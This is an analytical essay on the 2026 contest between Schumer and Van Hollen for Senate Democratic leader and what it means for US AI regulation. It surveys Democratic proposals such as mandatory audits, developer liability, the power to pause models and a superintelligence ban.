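In November 2026 Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said that Schumer and the party's Senate campaign committee had "sided with the crypto industry", according to The New Republic's *Van Hollen Calls Out Schumer for Siding With AIPAC and Crypto*. He added that two newly elected senators would not be in the Senate if party leaders had gotten the candidates they wanted. This second charge matters more for AI policy, because a leader who helps choose candidates can shape what his colleagues believe for years. Van Hollen was probably thinking partly of Abdul El-Sayed, who beat the centrist Haley Stevens in Michigan's Senate primary and had called for public ownership and "public governance" of AI.

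The biggest AI donors, however, gave mostly to Republicans. Besides the sums from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, Miller and colleagues report that Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas. Schumer's caution is therefore unlikely to come from gratitude to these donors. Fear of them is more plausible, since crypto money had helped to unseat Sherrod Brown in 2024. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called on Democrats in spring 2026 to refuse AI industry donations. Refusing them would keep Democrats from feeling indebted to the industry, but it would not stop a hostile super PAC from spending against them.

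Schumer's daughters' jobs give him a real conflict of interest that his colleagues have no good way to check. But the children's safety vote went against Meta's trade group, and nobody has tied either daughter's job to a particular decision.

### Jeffries's record

Jeffries announced a House Democratic commission on AI in December 2025. Heer objected to its members, including Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who, Heer wrote, owned more than $40 million of Microsoft stock. Axios reported that in January 2026 the Revolving Door Project and ten other groups urged Jeffries to offer an AI policy that broke with Trump's "deregulatory vision". Ted Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, told Axios that it was focused on getting a federal standard through Congress. A federal standard can mean tough national rules or a national law that cancels tough state ones, so his statement did little to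 reassure the critics.

The members Heer distrusted have since moved toward regulation, at least in public. In September, Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced a bill that would ask a federal standards agency for guidelines on tracking and controlling AI agents. Lieu co-sponsored the "kill switch" bill. He and Valerie Foushee, another of the commission's leaders, joined eight other members from both parties in asking House leaders to "immediately take up" AI oversight legislation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

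They addressed that letter to Jeffries as well as to Speaker Mike Johnson, but only Johnson could schedule a vote. Jeffries has never controlled the House floor, so his record has no equivalent of the 2022 antitrust bill. His choice of commission members is a reason for suspicion, but what he puts to a vote as speaker will be much better evidence.

### The contest

Van Hollen entered the race on November 12, nine days after the election. He made AI central to his campaign, and at a news conference on November 19 he said the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*).

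The same day, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who had endorsed neither man, wrote to both asking for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted strong third-party evaluation, protection against cyber and biological threats, and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

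In February, Hickenlooper reintroduced a bill with Maria Cantwell and two Republicans that would authorize CAISI to develop standards and promote research partnerships, according to a press release from his office, *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation* (2026). By November, he had shifted to discussing a ban on a whole method of building AI, although the party still had the same leader.

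Van Hollen replied on November 22 by committing to pursue basic AI safety legislation within his first 100 days as majority leader. He wanted the law to require independent evaluation of leading developers' models and practices. He also wanted companies to be liable for risks they create during internal development, even with models they never release. That would fill a gap in ordinary product liability, which mostly covers things a company sells. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, adds that he wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own technical advice until 1995.

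Schumer's office did not publicly offer a comparable plan. A spokesperson told Giella that he was working with incoming committee chairs on an "ambitious AI agenda" covering national security, workers and consumers, while "keeping America at the forefront of innovation". His recent actions were mostly requests for information. In September he sought a classified briefing for senators on model testing, China and cyberattacks, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). In November he asked the administration to investigate nationwide technology outages. His most specific promise was to protect consumers from the energy costs of data centers. None of this shows whether he would support mandatory audits or a power to halt a model.

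Schumer won 38–12 in a caucus of 56. According to Common Dreams, The Hill's Alex Bolton reported that 54 members voted and that four of their ballots were spoiled. Josh Turek, the senator-elect from Iowa, probably cast one of the spoiled ballots, since he said he voted for Senator Tammy Duckworth, who was not running.

Reports disagree about who did not vote. The New Republic's *Schumer Wins Senate Leader Despite Voters Demanding Change* names Chris Murphy, who was recovering from a stroke, and Dick Durbin. But Durbin is retiring and will not be in the new caucus, and Jon Ossoff's office said he had voted for neither candidate, so the second non-voter was more likely Ossoff. The ballot was secret, and the totals come from unnamed people, but Schumer would still have won 38–18 if all six had voted for Van Hollen.

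The result is weak evidence of what Democratic senators think about AI. In an Associated Press account carried by WPXI, critics complained mainly about Schumer's 2025 vote to keep the government open and about Israel's war in Gaza. His supporters credited him with recruiting winning candidates and raising money. The New Republic's *The TNR Blue Book* said the race had made health care the big issue for 2027. Some of Van Hollen's votes came from moderates such as Adam Hamilton of Kansas, who said he disagreed with Van Hollen on policy.

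### What Democrats propose

Democrats had not settled on one bill by early December, and the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. The Democrats' proposals cover most levels of constraint.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Hickenlooper, Cantwell and two Republicans | Authorize CAISI to develop standards | Voluntary commitment |
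| AI safety board | Mark Warner, Brian Schatz, Andy Kim | Create a permanent board in the Commerce Department | Depends on the board's powers |
| Six principles | Cantwell | Set enforceable standards, require independent audits before release, require incident reports | Mandatory independent evaluation |
| CLAIM Act draft | Trahan | Let people sue developers over harmful conduct by AI systems | Legal liability |
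| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Put evaluators inside the largest labs and let the government pause models | Power to halt a model |
| Superintelligence ban | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | Permanently forbid developing or deploying superintelligence | Ban |

Cantwell's principles may matter most, because she is in line to chair the Commerce Committee. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* (2026), her plan would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write the safety standards. The plan is still a framework, and the hardest question is what would happen to a model that failed its audit. If nothing stopped the model's release, the plan would share the main weakness of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

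The safety board proposed by Warner, Schatz and Kim is harder to assess. A permanent board could withstand changes of leadership better than CAISI has, but it would help little if it could only give advice. Schatz became the second-ranking Senate Democrat on December 1, so the new leadership includes a sponsor of at least one AI safety bill.

Trahan (2026) described further changes to the FRONTIER Act in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. She now wants the government to be able to order fixes or pause a model whenever a developer fails to deal adequately with catastrophic risk, not only when a disaster is imminent. She also wants developers to report near misses. Her draft CLAIM Act would make a developer liable when its system does something that would be illegal for a person to do, without overriding state law.

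Sanders's ban is the strictest. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary that defines superintelligence partly as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Models already beat most people at mathematics and programming, so a court would have to decide how many abilities a system must match before the ban applies. Sanders would reply that audits are useless against a technology nobody can control, and he has a point if the danger is that great. But an American ban would not bind China, so he would also need an international agreement.

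Other Democrats put more weight on the industry's success. Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly, Adam Schiff and Warner asked the administration for a "transparent, durable, and standardized" framework, according to Senator Gillibrand's office. They criticized the administration's case-by-case approach for threatening American innovation and failing to address security risks. El-Sayed, by contrast, wants an independent agency with power to police developers. A leader who needs nearly every Democrat to pass a bill has to find something that both groups will support.

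### Select committee, joint committee or caucus

Democrats also disagree about where in Congress to write the rules. Hickenlooper proposed a Senate select committee on AI, while Van Hollen preferred a joint committee with members from both chambers. Both said their committees would complement the existing ones, and Van Hollen's would not take over the existing committees' legislative work.

Incoming chairs were cool toward a joint committee. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, told the Associated Press that he would "want to see the specifics", and Sanders, who expects to chair the health and labor committee, did not endorse it either. Any leader would have faced their reluctance. As of December 1, Schumer had not said where he stood, according to Lau and colleagues.

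A new committee would make it easier to consider AI as a whole, since different committees now handle its effects on jobs, weapons, electricity and children. But a committee that cannot send bills to the floor would mostly hold discussions, as the 2023 forums already did. Hickenlooper himself told the Associated Press that there was a perception "we haven't done anything" since then.

In November, a bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus launched in the House with more than two dozen members. George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, lead it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. They plan to help write bills and to find out quickly what happened when an AI system fails. A caucus has no formal power to advance legislation or issue subpoenas, but this one could help Democrats find the Republican votes they need.

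### Would another leader have made a difference?

Van Hollen had promised to pursue AI safety legislation within the first hundred days, yet he told CBS that he did not expect "a big disagreement on the first hundred days" and that his clear differences with Schumer would come in the 631 days after that. Either he thought Schumer would pursue much the same law, or he was not thinking of AI when he said it.

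He did endorse a rule change that would limit a leader's control of the floor. The proposal, from Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, would give some bipartisan bills a fast route from committee to a vote. Bills taking this route would need the votes of two-thirds of senators to pass, more than the 60 needed to end a filibuster. If Schumer was right that the 2022 antitrust bill lacked 60 votes, it would have failed under this rule too, though senators would have had to vote on it in public.

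Any leader would also face the filibuster and Trump's veto. *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge* (Smith and Worcester, 2026) reports that Schumer has said Democrats may use the budget process to act without Republicans. The rule that made Cruz turn the state moratorium into a funding condition would let Democrats tax data centers this way but probably not require audits. Jewish Insider's *Schumer handily defeats Van Hollen in Senate majority leader race* (2026) reports that he also promised to discuss "at great length" whether to weaken or end the filibuster. Even if Democrats ended it, Trump could still veto bills until January 2029.

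Analysts disagree about whether a strong law can pass before then. Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published the day after the election, predicted that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He argued that Democrats need only four Republican senators and that Trump's defeat might lead him to sign something he would once have refused. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects many federal bills and hearings, and thinks a broad override of state laws is unlikely. National Law Review is more doubtful and warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election.

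Hashim's argument about the Senate is stronger than his argument about Trump. In September the Republican majority leader, John Thune, was already negotiating with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a "duty of care". Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that, under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also discussing how the government could ask a federal court to block unsafe models. If Thune and Cruz kept supporting those measures, Democrats would need only two more Republicans.

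But the same talks included a ban on states enforcing their own laws on some of these risks. Cantwell has opposed overriding state laws with a comprehensive federal one, although in the spring she signaled she was open to negotiating over the White House's framework. A majority leader may therefore have to choose between a bill that most Democrats like and one that can get 60 votes, and Van Hollen would have faced the same choice.

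Trump is less likely to change his position, and he suggested in September that he would not sign new rules. Sanders still sees a chance. He told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that Trump is a good politician who "changes his mind every day". Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Claims Journal, in *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

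The most basic objection to the case for new leaders is that senators choose their leader. If most of the caucus wanted strict AI rules and Schumer were the obstacle, he would have had a harder time winning 38 votes, although senators had many other reasons to support him. Industry-friendly Democrats would also keep their votes under any leader. Newsom and Hochul softened their states' bills without Schumer's involvement, and Ritchie Torres's views and Gottheimer's investments don't depend on who leads the Senate Democrats.

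Still, a leader has some power independent of his colleagues' views. He can hold a vote he expects to lose, which would force Republicans to oppose audits in public, and he decides what to trade away in the last days of negotiations over the defense bill. The choice of leader could matter most in 2029 if a Democratic president takes office then, because the Senate's leader may decide whether AI rules are worth ending the filibuster for. Schumer said after the vote that he had given no assurance about leaving in 2028, and that no senator had asked him for one.
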